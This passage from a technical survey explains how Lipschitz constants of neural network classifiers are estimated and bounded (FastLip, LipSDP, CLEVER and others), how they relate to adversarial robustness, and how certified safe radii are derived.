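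FastLip can overestimate the Lipschitz constant because it treats the undecided units as independent. For example, the function 10σ(x − 0.01) − 10σ(−x − 0.01) is flat between −0.01 and 0.01 and has a slope of 10 on either side. Its slope is 10a₁ + 10a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are 1 when their units are on and 0 when they are off. The two units can never be on together, so the exact constant on the ball of radius 0.1 around 0 is 10. FastLip adds both contributions because each unit may be on, and returns 20.

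LipLP drops LipMIP's whole-number requirement, so a unit can be partly on. It keeps some of the link between the two units, because the more one is on, the less the other can be. With the tightest linear constraints, it gives about 18.2 for this function. LipLP is also much easier to solve than LipMIP, and took a quarter of a second on the MNIST networks. Its average error there was 39 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for FastLip.

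Methods that carry such ranges or linear limits through the layers are called bound propagation. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) list Shi and colleagues (2022) as one of the scalable versions for local constants, with distances in ℓ∞. They also say that such methods can be combined with branch and bound, which divides the region into parts and bounds each part separately. In the example, cutting the ball at 0 is enough to find the exact constant. Only one unit can be on in each half, so FastLip returns 10 for both, and the larger of the two bounds is exact. In a real network, the number of parts can grow very quickly.

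LipSDP, another method in the comparison table, works with ℓ2 distances and starts from a property of the activation function. Between any two inputs to a unit, the change in its output, Δφ, lies between α and β times the change in its input, Δv. For a ReLU, α is 0 and β is 1. In one inequality, this is

$$(\Delta\phi-\alpha\,\Delta v)(\Delta\phi-\beta\,\Delta v)\le 0.$$

LipSDP gives each unit's inequality a non-negative weight and combines the inequalities into one large matrix condition with an unknown F. If the condition holds, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most √(1/F), so a solver looks for the weights that allow the largest F. This semidefinite program takes a great deal of computation for deep networks. The resulting bound also doesn't depend on the ball, because the slopes 0 and 1 are limits over all inputs.

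Xu and Sivaranjani split the large program into a sequence of small ones, one per layer, and pass a matrix from each layer to the next that carries information from the earlier layers. Computation time then grows only in proportion to the depth. They also use the ball by computing a certified Lipschitz constant from the input to each unit. This limits how far the unit's input can move from its value at the centre, which brings the slopes α and β closer together.

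Suppose a ReLU unit's input is 3 at the centre of a ball and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the ball has radius 1, the input stays between 1 and 5, so the unit is always on and the lower and upper bounds on its slope are both 1. If the radius is 2, the input range is −1 to 7, so the slope bounds are 0 and 1. Tighter slope bounds give a tighter bound for the next layer, which may show that more units there are always on or always off, and so on to the output.

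In a very small ball, the bound should equal the Jacobian norm at the centre, and Xu and Sivaranjani report that their bounds approach that norm as the region shrinks. This confirms that the method uses local information, but it is the easiest test of tightness because the Jacobian already gives the answer at such a small radius. A harder test is how quickly the bound rises once the region is large enough for units to switch.

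One group of their tests uses random ReLU networks with five inputs, 5 to 25 layers, and 10 to 60 units per layer, on a ball of radius 1. These networks are far deeper than the MNIST networks that LipMIP solved exactly, which had 60 hidden units in total. But they are fully connected and have only five inputs, so they are very different from a convolutional classifier with 3,072 inputs.

A method's tightness also depends on the size of the region. In Jordan and Dimakis's small MNIST balls, FastLip's error was about half of LipSDP's. On the whole cube of synthetic inputs, where ranges provide very little information for FastLip to use, its error was ten times LipSDP's. A ranking of upper bounds at one radius may therefore reverse at another.

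### Combining a lower and an upper value

In the MNIST comparison, random gradients gave a lower bound 42 per cent below the exact constant on average, and LipLP gave an upper bound 39 per cent above it. The two are directly comparable because both methods bounded the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient for the same networks, over the same ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1.

Without LipMIP's exact value of 100, the two numbers would show only that the true value lay between 58 and 139. The lower value would therefore be at most 58 per cent too low, and it was actually 42 per cent too low. A PGD search could replace the random gradients in this calculation. If the search finds a value s and the certified upper bound on the same ball is u, the search has missed at most a share 1 − s/u of the centred maximum, because u is also an upper bound on that maximum. A small gap between s and u means that both are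 accurate, but a large gap could come from a poor search or a loose upper bound.

The toy values 144.2 and 389.1 are also valid lower and upper bounds on the global ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. The two ImageNet bounds are valid too, but they are 40 orders of magnitude apart, which is too far to be useful in practice.

Comparing an estimate with an upper bound from a different paper takes much more care. An ℓ2 bound such as Xu and Sivaranjani's can serve as the upper bound for an empirical Lipschitz constant of the 2020 kind on CIFAR-10 only if its ℓ2 ball contains the whole ℓ∞ ball. For an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, the ℓ2 radius must be about 1.7. The bound must then be multiplied by about 175 to account for the change to ℓ1 outputs and ℓ∞ inputs. Each conversion is valid, but together they can make even a tight ℓ2 bound almost useless.

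Unnecessary conversions between norms also loosen bounds. On the MNIST networks with distances in ℓ1, Jordan and Dimakis report an average error of 16,147 per cent for LipSDP. They multiplied its ℓ2 bound by 28, the square root of the number of inputs, for both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The factor is needed only for ℓ∞. An ℓ1 distance is never smaller than the ℓ2 distance, so an ℓ2 bound already holds for ℓ1. Without the factor, LipSDP's ℓ1 value would have been about 5.8 times the exact constant instead of 162 times.

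## What the estimate has shown about trained models

Exact solvers are too slow for full-sized image classifiers, so researchers have mostly used estimates from adversarial search to compare one trained model with another. A good example is the 2020 comparison in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

### Six ways of training a classifier

Several earlier papers had argued that a classifier must give up some accuracy to become robust. One possible reason is that images of different classes lie so close together that small balls around them overlap. Yang and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance in ℓ∞ was 0.212, almost seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. It was 0.737 on MNIST and, after they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, 0.180 on Restricted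 ImageNet and 0.094 on SVHN. All four distances are more than twice the attack radius, so the balls don't overlap.

They then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier gives each class a score equal to the input's distance from the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. For a picture of a cat, the cat score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the picture by up to r changes each score by at most 1, so no other score can drop below the cat score. Each score has a slope of at most 1/r. The separation measured on CIFAR-10 gives an r of 0.106, so the limit is about 9.4 per class. The 2020 formula adds up ten outputs, so its value for this classifier can be up to about 94.

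Neural networks can represent such classifiers. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images as well, the networks classified at least 99.9 per cent of those images correctly under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Training on test images is not a valid way to build a classifier, but the result shows that a suitable network exists. It was still unclear why normal training doesn't find one, and the empirical Lipschitz constant was a way to check whether existing methods at least produce smooth networks.

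Natural training minimises the classification loss on unmodified images. Gradient regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the loss gradient at each image, and locally linear regularisation penalises a loss that deviates from a linear function inside the ball. Adversarial training replaces each image with the worst perturbed copy that an attack can find. Robust self-training uses both the original and the perturbed copy, with weight λ on the perturbed copy. Its original version also uses unlabelled images, which Yang and colleagues left out to keep the comparison fair. TRADES adds a penalty, with weight β, on the largest difference between the network's predictions at the image and at any other point in the ball.

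The table gives results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on Restricted ImageNet, with images of 64 × 64 pixels. Adversarial accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a ten-step PGD attack. Each row comes from a single training run.

| Training method | Constant, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Constant, Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
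|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 425.71 | 0.00 | 32,228.51 | 7.89 |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.53 | 21.32 | 886.75 | 62.14 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 94.68 | 22.05 | 4,795.66 | 52.62 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 20.67 | 39.58 | 451.57 | 79.24 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 23.15 | 40.89 | 355.43 | 79.69 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 23.80 | 41.75 | 394.40 | 81.41 |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 43.51 | 287.97 | 82.25 |
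| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 43.66 | 2,144.66 | 79.90 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 46.63 | 396.67 | 82.28 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 48.58 | 200.90 | 82.13 |

Multiplying the estimated constant by the radius of the ball gives the most that a network's logits can change in total within the ball for an average image, if the search found the true maxima. For the ten logits of a CIFAR-10 network, this limit is 13.2 with natural training, 0.8 with adversarial training and 0.4 with TRADES at β = 6. The naturally trained network classified 93.81 per cent of unmodified test images correctly, but none correctly under the attack.

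### How well the constant tracks robustness

Yang and colleagues describe local smoothness as "mostly correlated" with adversarial accuracy, which is fair across all ten CIFAR-10 networks. The rank correlation between the estimated Lipschitz constant and adversarial accuracy is −0.68 for those networks, where −1 would mean that a smoother network is always more robust. On Restricted ImageNet it is −0.76.

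Most of this correlation comes from the three least robust methods, though, which are natural training and the two regularisation methods. Without them, it shrinks to −0.11 on CIFAR-10 and −0.39 on Restricted ImageNet. Among five of the remaining seven CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial accuracy rises with the constant at every step, from 39.58 per cent at a constant of 20.67 to 43.66 per cent at 28.01. So the constant separates robust networks from fragile ones fairly well, but it's a poor guide to which of two robust networks is more robust.

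In some pairs of networks, the constant tracks adversarial accuracy even less closely. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and adversarial training have nearly the same constant, 28.53 and 26.23, but the second network has twice the adversarial accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 has a constant more than seven times that of adversarial training, but its adversarial accuracy is only 2.35 percentage points lower. Gradient regularisation has less than half the constant of that TRADES network, and its adversarial accuracy is almost 18 points lower. On CIFAR-10, the network with locally linear regularisation has a constant of 94.68, about what the theorem's perfectly robust classifier could have, but its adversarial accuracy is 22 per cent.

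Very strong smoothing can also reduce robustness. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every image the same scores has a constant of 0 but cannot tell classes apart. On the smaller of two MNIST networks, TRADES with β = 6 gave a constant of 2.87 and an adversarial accuracy of 93.68 per cent, compared with 8.84 and 97.21 per cent for adversarial training. About half of the difference in adversarial accuracy is ordinary error, because accuracy on unmodified images also fell, from 99.31 to 97.54 per cent.

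The link between a lower constant and higher adversarial accuracy looks much stronger when the training method stays fixed and something else changes. Yang and colleagues trained both MNIST networks with all ten settings in the table, and the larger network had the lower constant and the higher adversarial accuracy every time. Robust self-training on CIFAR-10 is a counterexample, because the constant and the adversarial accuracy rose together when λ changed.

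A ten-step gradient search produces both the Lipschitz estimate and the adversarial accuracy, so adversarial accuracy is not a fully independent check on the estimate. A network with masked gradients would look both smooth and robust, and a few such networks could create a correlation by themselves. Yang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a second attack, which targets each wrong class in turn, but that attack also follows gradients.

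### Adding dropout

The robust networks had a different problem, overfitting. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on about 93 per cent of its training images but only 43.5 per cent of the test images. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropout, an old remedy that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. They used a rate of 50 per cent for SVHN and 20 per cent for CIFAR-10.

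| Dataset and training method | Constant without dropout | Constant with dropout | Adversarial accuracy without | Adversarial accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, natural | 149.82 | 152.38 | 2.66 | 1.52 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 16.51 | 11.68 | 54.17 | 57.90 |
| SVHN, robust self-training, λ = 2 | 23.17 | 17.59 | 51.39 | 55.22 |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 3 | 10.15 | 4.99 | 54.37 | 62.41 |
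| SVHN, TRADES, β = 6 | 5.20 | 3.30 | 58.12 | 63.24 |
| CIFAR-10, natural | 425.71 | 384.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 26.23 | 31.59 | 43.51 | 43.07 |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training, λ = 2 | 23.80 | 34.45 | 41.75 | 40.24 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 14.69 | 46.63 | 49.01 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 8.13 | 48.58 | 52.32 |

The constant rose with dropout in three of the ten cases, although the paper claims at one point that dropout lowers it for all methods. The rise for natural training on SVHN was under 2 per cent and may be noise, but on CIFAR-10 it was 20 per cent for adversarial training and 45 per cent for robust self-training.

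These three exceptions are decent evidence that the constant is linked to robustness, because adversarial accuracy fell in all of them. In the six other cases where adversarial accuracy changed, it rose and the constant fell. A drop of 0.44 percentage points in a single run could easily be chance, so the perfect agreement across these nine cases may be partly luck, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. Accuracy on unmodified images rose in all ten cases, including the three where the constant rose.

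### A tenfold constant with the same predictions

Rescaling a network's logits changes its Lipschitz constant but not its predictions or its true robustness, as the earlier example of the last layer showed. Depending on the scaling factor, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network can have a constant of 2.6 or 262.

Rescaling a classifier's logits changes its margin and its Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so the quotient of the two stays the same. *LiST* makes this argument about temperature scaling, a common way to correct an overconfident classifier by dividing its logits by one number, T. This division doesn't change the radius within which the margin and the constant guarantee the same prediction, so temperature scaling can improve the calibration of a classifier's confidence without making the classifier more robust.

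For example, one model might have a constant of 40 and a typical margin of 8, while another has a constant of 10 and a typical margin of 1. The second model's output changes twice as fast per unit of margin, so it is probably easier to attack, even though it looks four times as smooth by the constant alone. Anyone who reports a constant should report the margins too, preferably by dividing each image's search value by its own margin before averaging.

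Training can unintentionally change the scale of the logits. TRADES penalises changes in the predicted probabilities, and a network can reduce those changes just by making less confident predictions everywhere. This may explain some of the drop in the empirical Lipschitz constant from 26.23 for adversarial training to 13.05 for TRADES with β = 6. The tables of constants don't include margins, so it's impossible to tell how much.

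Margins may also explain why gradient regularisation did so badly on CIFAR-10. Its constant allows a total logit change of about 0.9 inside the ball, yet the attack changed the prediction from correct to wrong on roughly 59 per cent of the test images. Either those images had margins below 0.9, or the model was steeper than average around them, or the search missed the steep parts. The last explanation is plausible because gradient regularisation flattens the loss at the image itself but doesn't penalise steepness further out, so the search may start on a flat patch with little gradient to follow. Computing the ratio at each adversarial example the attack found would be an easy way to check.

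*LiST* gives further evidence that a lower constant isn't always better. Its networks have layers built to keep the global ℓ2 constant below a limit L, so L is a bound the designer enforces rather than a value found by search. The table shows averages over three runs on CIFAR-10. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

| Enforced limit L | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under attack |
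|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14 | 47.45 |
| 4 | 78.17 | 51.80 |
| 16 | 85.49 | 46.14 |
| 32 | 86.73 | 41.93 |
| 128 | 88.55 | 32.76 |

Accuracy under attack peaks at L = 4. At lower limits, the network can't separate the classes as well, and the errors it makes even without an attack outweigh the gain in smoothness. The rows differ in robustness because training under a different limit, unlike rescaling a finished network, produces a different function.

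The paper's own method chooses L by calibration, matching the classifier's confidence to how often it is right. After each pass through the training data, it computes the temperature T that would best correct the network's confidence and divides L by T. This tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting values between 0.01 and 10 all led L to within 3 per cent of the same value, about 35. With 1,000 training images instead of 50,000, L settled at 5.2. Although that limit was almost seven times lower, the network was less robust, with 33 per cent accuracy under attack instead of 42. The size of a constant can thus depend on how much confidence the training data justify.

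### Numbers from different datasets

Naturally trained networks have empirical Lipschitz constants of 23 or 67 on MNIST, depending on the network, 150 on SVHN, 426 on CIFAR-10 and 32,229 on Restricted ImageNet. The datasets differ in too many ways for a ranking by these constants to mean much.

Restricted ImageNet's estimate used a smaller radius than CIFAR-10's, 0.005 rather than 0.031, but that can't explain why it is so much higher. The centred maximum never falls as the ball grows, so raising the radius to 0.031 could not narrow the gap. The number of inputs explains a little of it. A 64 × 64 colour image has four times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and if a linear model's weights stay the same typical size, its slope in ℓ∞ is also four times as large. That still leaves a factor of about 19. The two networks also have different architectures and optimisers, and probably different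 logit scales.

The Restricted ImageNet value is itself odd. Multiplying it by the radius gives a total change of 161 across nine logits, or about 18 per class, from a shift of little more than one brightness step per pixel. The network's logits may be that large, or a few extreme images could have raised the average. The median or the full distribution over images would settle the question.

Class counts and input scales cause similar problems. The 2020 formula has ten times as many terms for a model with 100 classes as for one with 10. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the constant by 255. Many programs also divide pixel values by their standard deviation, often around 0.25, before passing them to the network. Measuring distances after that step divides the constant by about four.

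### Weighting the members of an ensemble

An ensemble combines several networks in the hope that their errors cancel. *The robust way to stack and bag* used the empirical Lipschitz constant to set how much each member influences the result. Its bagged ensembles average the members' outputs, with weights inversely proportional to their constants. Its stacked ensembles feed the outputs to another small network, the meta-learner, which produces the final output.

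The paper adopts the 2020 formula. The passage introducing it doesn't specify the radius or the number of search steps, so the paper's constants can safely be compared only with each other. The members are MNIST networks with two, four and five layers, in fully connected and convolutional versions.

| Network | Constant, fully connected | Accuracy under PGD | Constant, convolutional | Accuracy under PGD |
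|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 24.23 | 12.8 | 13.48 | 28.8 |
| Four layers | 18.59 | 45.7 | 4.65 | 79.5 |
| Five layers | 12.45 | 48.4 | 2.48 | 87.4 |
| Bagged, inverse weights | 14.21 | 52.9 | 3.87 | 86.5 |
| Bagged, equal weights | 18.28 | 50.3 | 6.40 | 78.8 |
| Bagged, reversed weights | 20.37 | 51.9 | 7.20 | 38.3 |
| Stacked | 12.41 | 56.2 | 3.27 | 94.5 |

For the convolutional networks, inverse weights give more than twice the accuracy of reversed weights, but the bagged ensemble still does no better than its own five-layer member. For the fully connected networks, all three weightings give accuracies within three points of each other, and the reversed weights beat the equal ones despite a higher Lipschitz constant. The stacked ensemble is the best in both groups, and in the convolutional group its constant is higher than that of the five-layer network it beats.

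The paper lists a PGD radius of 0.01, a tenth of the radius in its single-step attack. This is hard to believe because Yang and colleagues' smaller naturally trained MNIST network still had 59.83 per cent accuracy at a radius of 0.1. The 0.01 may be the step size rather than the radius.

Multiplying one member's logits by 10 doesn't change its contribution to an inverse-weighted vote, because its Lipschitz constant also rises tenfold and its weight relative to the others drops to a tenth. The paper doesn't mention this property. The rule for stacking, however, does depend on scale. It requires the meta-learner's Lipschitz constant to stay below a limit, which is 1/√3 for three equally steep members. Shrinking the outputs of any meta-learner with a finite constant can bring it under that limit without changing a prediction, so meeting the limit can't be what made the stacked ensembles robust.

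### A test of the law of robustness

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) proves that a model that fits noisy training data very closely must have a Lipschitz constant at least of order $n^{1/d}$, however many parameters it has. Here n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. *Does Order Matter* (Mandal et al., 2026) reports that a lower bound on the constant for MNIST scales on the order this law predicts.

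MNIST is a weak test of that prediction. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so going from 1,000 training images to all 60,000 multiplies $n^{1/d}$ by $60^{1/784}$, an increase of about half a per cent. Differences between training runs would normally be larger than that. If the digits effectively varied in only 13 directions, the predicted increase would be 37 per cent, which an experiment could detect, but the result would then depend on how the experimenter chose the number 13. The law also gives only a lower limit, so a constant that grew much faster would still satisfy it.

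The measured quantity also differs from the one in the law, which is the largest slope anywhere in the input space, for a model with a single output and distances in ℓ2. An average of centred maxima around test images could stay flat while that slope grew. In what appears to be a later version of the same paper, More, Das and colleagues (2026) present only theory and leave the experiments to future work. They find that the order $n^{1/d}$ still holds when they consider all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, but that the limit also depends on the perturbation radius when they consider only functions with low error.

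## What the estimate can and cannot certify

An estimate of the Lipschitz constant is enough for researchers to compare training methods. But they need a proven upper bound to calculate a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction for a particular image. If they use an estimate instead, that distance is no longer guaranteed.

### From a bound to a safe radius

Take an image x with predicted class c and margin m. For the prediction to change at another point x′, some rival class j has to catch up with c. The gap between their scores is at least m at x, so the drop in c's score plus the rise in j's score must come to at least m. Both changes count towards the ℓ1 output change. If L is a valid upper bound on the centred maximum over the ball of radius ε, then

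$$m\le \bigl(f_c(x)-f_c(x')\bigr)+\bigl(f_j(x')-f_j(x)\bigr)\le \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert_1\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty ,$$

so x′ is at least m/L away from x. The bound holds only inside the ball, so the label cannot change within any distance less than the smaller of ε and m/L.

A bound on the centred maximum is enough because x is always one of the two points. A bound on the local Lipschitz constant also works, but it can be much larger, which makes the radius smaller. The guarantee also covers misclassified images, whose incorrect labels are equally stable.

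The safe radius formula depends on how L measures the output. If L bounds each score's rate of change separately, the score of class c can fall while that of class j rises, so the gap between them can shrink by up to 2L per unit of distance and the safe radius is m/(2L). *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* proves this as Lemma 4.1 for a classifier that predicts the class with the lowest score.

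When output changes are measured in ℓ2, the gap closes fastest if c falls and j rises by the same amount a. The gap then shrinks by 2a while the ℓ2 change is √2·a, so the radius is m/(√2·L). Xu and Sivaranjani and *LiST* both use this formula and credit it to a 2018 paper by Tsuzuku and colleagues.

One can also bound the slope of the gap f_c − f_j directly, as Hein and Andriushchenko did. Weng and colleagues give a simpler proof that also covers ReLU networks. They divide the gap for each rival class j by the bound on its slope, take the smallest result and cap it at the radius of the ball.

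The made-up pair of points from earlier, with scores (4.0, 1.5, −0.5) and (3.4, 1.8, −0.2) at a distance of 0.03, shows how the four versions compare. Suppose no other point in a ball of radius 0.1 gives a higher ratio by any of the four measures. The margin at the first point is 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5.

| What L limits | L | Formula | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all score changes (ℓ1) | 40 | m/L | 0.063 |
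| Each score separately | 20 | m/(2L) | 0.063 |
| ℓ2 change in the scores | 24.5 | m/(√2·L) | 0.072 |
| Gap between the top two scores | 30 | m/L | 0.083 |

With exact values of L, bounding the gap never gives a smaller radius than the other three, because it ignores changes that don't affect the gap. The ℓ1 version can give a much smaller radius than necessary when there are many classes. If all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 network can change equally fast, the ℓ1 radius is a fifth of the radius from the per-score limit.

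The certified radius also depends on the choice of ball. Suppose an image has a margin m of 4 and valid ℓ1 bounds L of 20, 30 and 80 on balls of radius 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The smallest ball gives m/L = 0.2, which is capped at the ball's radius of 0.05. The middle ball gives 0.133, capped at 0.1, and the largest gives 0.05. The middle ball certifies the largest radius here, so trying several balls can improve the certificate.

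### Why a search value cannot replace the bound

Suppose the margin is 4, ε is 0.1 and a search returns 50. Substituting 50 for L gives a safe radius of 0.08. But if the true centred maximum is 200, the formula guarantees a radius of only 0.02.

The difference can hide a real adversarial example. For example, at a distance of 0.025, the predicted class's logit might fall by 2.5 and the runner-up's rise by 2.5. The output then changes by 5, which gives a ratio of 200, and the runner-up leads by 1. The search missed this point, which lies at less than a third of the supposedly safe distance.

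Every valid bound for this ball is at least 50, so the formula could guarantee a distance of at most 0.08, and the estimate alone does not guarantee even that. The classifier's prediction may still be stable over a larger distance, since the formula assumes that all of the output change goes into closing the gap.

Multiplying the search value by a safety factor doesn't solve the problem. In Jordan and Dimakis's MNIST test, random gradients fell 42 per cent short of the exact constant on average, which would make the radius about 72 per cent too large. Doubling the estimate would cover that average shortfall, but another network's shortfall could be larger. Their hardness theorem makes it very unlikely that any fast method has a fixed factor that works for every network.

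Averaging makes the estimate less reliable as a certificate, even when all the values being averaged are exact. In the earlier example, 99 inputs have a centred maximum of 10 and one has a centred maximum of 1,000, so the mean is 19.9. If every margin is 4 and the balls are large enough, dividing the margin by the mean gives a safe radius of about 0.2 for every input, but the guaranteed radius for the steep input is only 0.004.

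An average of exact values or valid upper bounds limits how many steep images the set can contain, but doesn't identify them. If the mean is 20, at most one image in ten can have a centred maximum of 200 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the mean above 20. An average of search values gives no such limit.

### What the pair of points proves

A search returns two inputs and a ratio, which anyone with the model can check by running the model on both inputs. The pair proves that the centred maximum, the local constant and the global constant are all at least as large as the ratio, regardless of how the search found the pair or how accurate its gradients were.

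A pair of inputs found by the search can refute a claimed upper bound. Suppose the layers of a *LiST* network are supposed to enforce a limit of 4, and the search finds two images 0.5 apart whose logits differ by 2.1 in ℓ2. The ratio is 4.2, so the layers don't enforce the limit. One possible cause is stopping power iteration too early. This common method for estimating how much a layer can stretch its input approaches the true value from below, so stopping early leaves the layer slightly too steep. The same test can expose a bug in software that computes certified bounds.

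A ratio found by the search can be compared with a claimed Lipschitz limit only if both use the same norms, region and input scaling. A ratio that exceeds the limit only slightly is worth recomputing in higher precision. A search that finds no violation is weak evidence that the limit holds, because it may have missed one.

A large ratio does not prove that the label changes. Suppose someone adds 1,000 times an image's average brightness to each of a classifier's ten logits. The gaps between logits stay the same, so the predictions do too. But brightening every pixel by ε now adds an extra 1,000ε to each logit, which can raise the ratio by as much as 10,000. The pair of points is also an adversarial example only if the classifier predicts different classes for them, in which case the distance between them is an upper limit on the safe radius.

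### CLEVER: an estimate used as a bound

CLEVER, the extreme-value method of Weng and colleagues, uses an estimated Lipschitz constant in the gap version of the formula. For each rival class, it draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball, computes the gradient of the gap at each point and keeps the largest gradient norm in each batch. According to extreme value theory, the distribution of such maxima can converge to only three families of curves. Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper end, and a function with a finite Lipschitz constant has bounded gradient norms. They fit the curve to the 500 maxima and take its upper end as L. The CLEVER score is the gap divided by L, capped at the ball's radius.

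A statistical test rarely rejected the fitted curves, which suggests that they describe the sampled maxima well. But the curves could fit just as well if all 512,000 points missed a narrow steep region, because the sampled maxima would not reflect it.

Comparing the scores with attacks is a harder test, because an adversarial example at a distance smaller than the score shows that the score is not a safe radius. Using ℓ2 distance, Weng and colleagues found such examples for at most 4 per cent of images on two ImageNet networks, MobileNet and ResNet-50. On Inception-v3, they found such examples for 15 to 25 per cent of images, depending on the target class, but they report that the distances were only slightly below the scores. The difference was much larger on a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer. When the target was the runner-up class, the average score was 0.599, but the attack succeeded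 at an average distance of 0.262.

One defence in the same experiments, the bounded ReLU, raised the score without making the network harder to attack. On MNIST, with the least likely class as the target, the average ℓ2 score rose from 1.257 to 3.312, while the average distance of the adversarial examples fell slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349. A bounded ReLU is constant above a fixed limit, so its gradient there is zero, and the sampled gradients may have missed slopes that the attack still found. Weng and colleagues took the higher scores as evidence that the defended network was more resilient, which is hard to reconcile with the attack distances.

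### Goodfellow's counterexample

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the CLEVER score can fail badly. He puts a staircase function h, which rounds each pixel to one of a fixed set of levels, in front of a sensitive network g. The combined model g(h(x)) is about as easy to fool as g, but its gradient is zero at all of CLEVER's random points, so it gets the best possible score.

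CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase function isn't one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp. This makes the model Lipschitz, but as the ramps get narrower, the chance that any sample lands on one goes to zero.

The ramps have to be extremely narrow for this to work on images. Goodfellow's illustration has 255 steps and ramps a fifth of a step wide. With 3,072 pixels, a random point would have about 600 of them on ramps, so its gradient would be far from zero. For there to be an even chance that 512,000 such points all miss every ramp, the ramps would have to take up less than about one part in two billion of each step. The second counterexample settles the theoretical question, but the practical danger is ordinary rounding, which has no ramps.

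His other objection is that computers round the result of every arithmetic operation, so a function on a computer changes only in jumps and, strictly speaking, is either constant or not Lipschitz. Saturated units can also have gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero. CLEVER gives no warning in either case. As Goodfellow writes, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and a user with a good score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the method has failed.

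### The reply

Six months later, Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that designers would use the score on networks whose workings they know. CLEVER is computed from the logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it. It samples many points, so some are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients. It computes gradients by backpropagation, which does not measure the tiny jumps that rounding creates.

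Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique from earlier work on breaking defences, has been proposed for the staircase functions that rounding creates. It applies the rounding as usual in the forward pass but treats it as the identity function in the backward pass. This usually works because a rounded image looks much like the original.

They tested BPDA on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images, skipping any that the network misclassified. One defence cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. The table gives the average ℓ2 scores:

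| Defence | Runner-up target | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| 3-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

Neither defence raised the score. Weng and colleagues concluded that the defences add no real robustness and that their results remedy Goodfellow's concerns.

The same paper derives a second-order score for smooth networks. It needs the gap γ, the gradient norm b at the image itself and the largest curvature a in the ball, and gives the radius

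$$r=\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a}.$$

With a gap of 4 and a gradient norm of 50, r is close to 0.08 when there is almost no curvature and about 0.052 when a is 1,000. The gap and gradient norm are easy to compute at the image, which is an advantage over the original score. But the method estimates a by random sampling and another extreme-value fit, so Goodfellow's objection still applies.

### What survives, and whether it reaches PGD

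Goodfellow's main claim, that CLEVER does not provide a guaranteed radius, still holds. The attack results in the original CLEVER paper already showed this without any artificial staircase. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, which shares four authors with that paper, accepts this but still considers the score a good estimate.

The reply shows that an evaluator who knows which layer masks the gradients can often work around it. But the resulting score is for a slightly different model, because the BPDA gradient is the gradient of the network without the rounding layer. Rounding can make the defended model much steeper. In the 3-bit experiment, a brightness of 160 stays at 160 but 159 becomes 128, so an attacker who darkens a pixel from 160 to 159 changes the network's input by 32 levels. The score doesn't include this jump, so it may still overstate the safe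 radius.

The objection also applies to PGD-based estimates, because PGD relies on gradients too. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and notes that evaluators who suspect it usually have to design a stronger attack, which takes time.

PGD computes the ratio from the model's actual outputs, though, so it can detect a jump that doesn't appear in any gradient. On a staircase function, a random start usually gives a ratio above zero, but the gradient then gives no useful direction for the search, so the result is little better than random sampling.

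BPDA also works better with PGD than with CLEVER. CLEVER makes the substitute gradient part of the estimate, while a PGD search uses it only to choose the next step and then measures the ratio on the real, defended model. Even a poor substitute therefore gives a valid lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, though not an upper bound.

### Certified radii

A certified radius uses a proven upper bound instead of the estimate. FastLip, described earlier, bounds the local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network and then applies the margin formula. The same 2018 paper presents Fast-Lin, which doesn't use the constant and directly bounds the gap between the predicted class's score and another class's score. It bounds each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative within the ball between two parallel lines, then propagates these bounds through the network. If the lower bound on the gap is above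 zero for every other class, no point in the ball can change the label.

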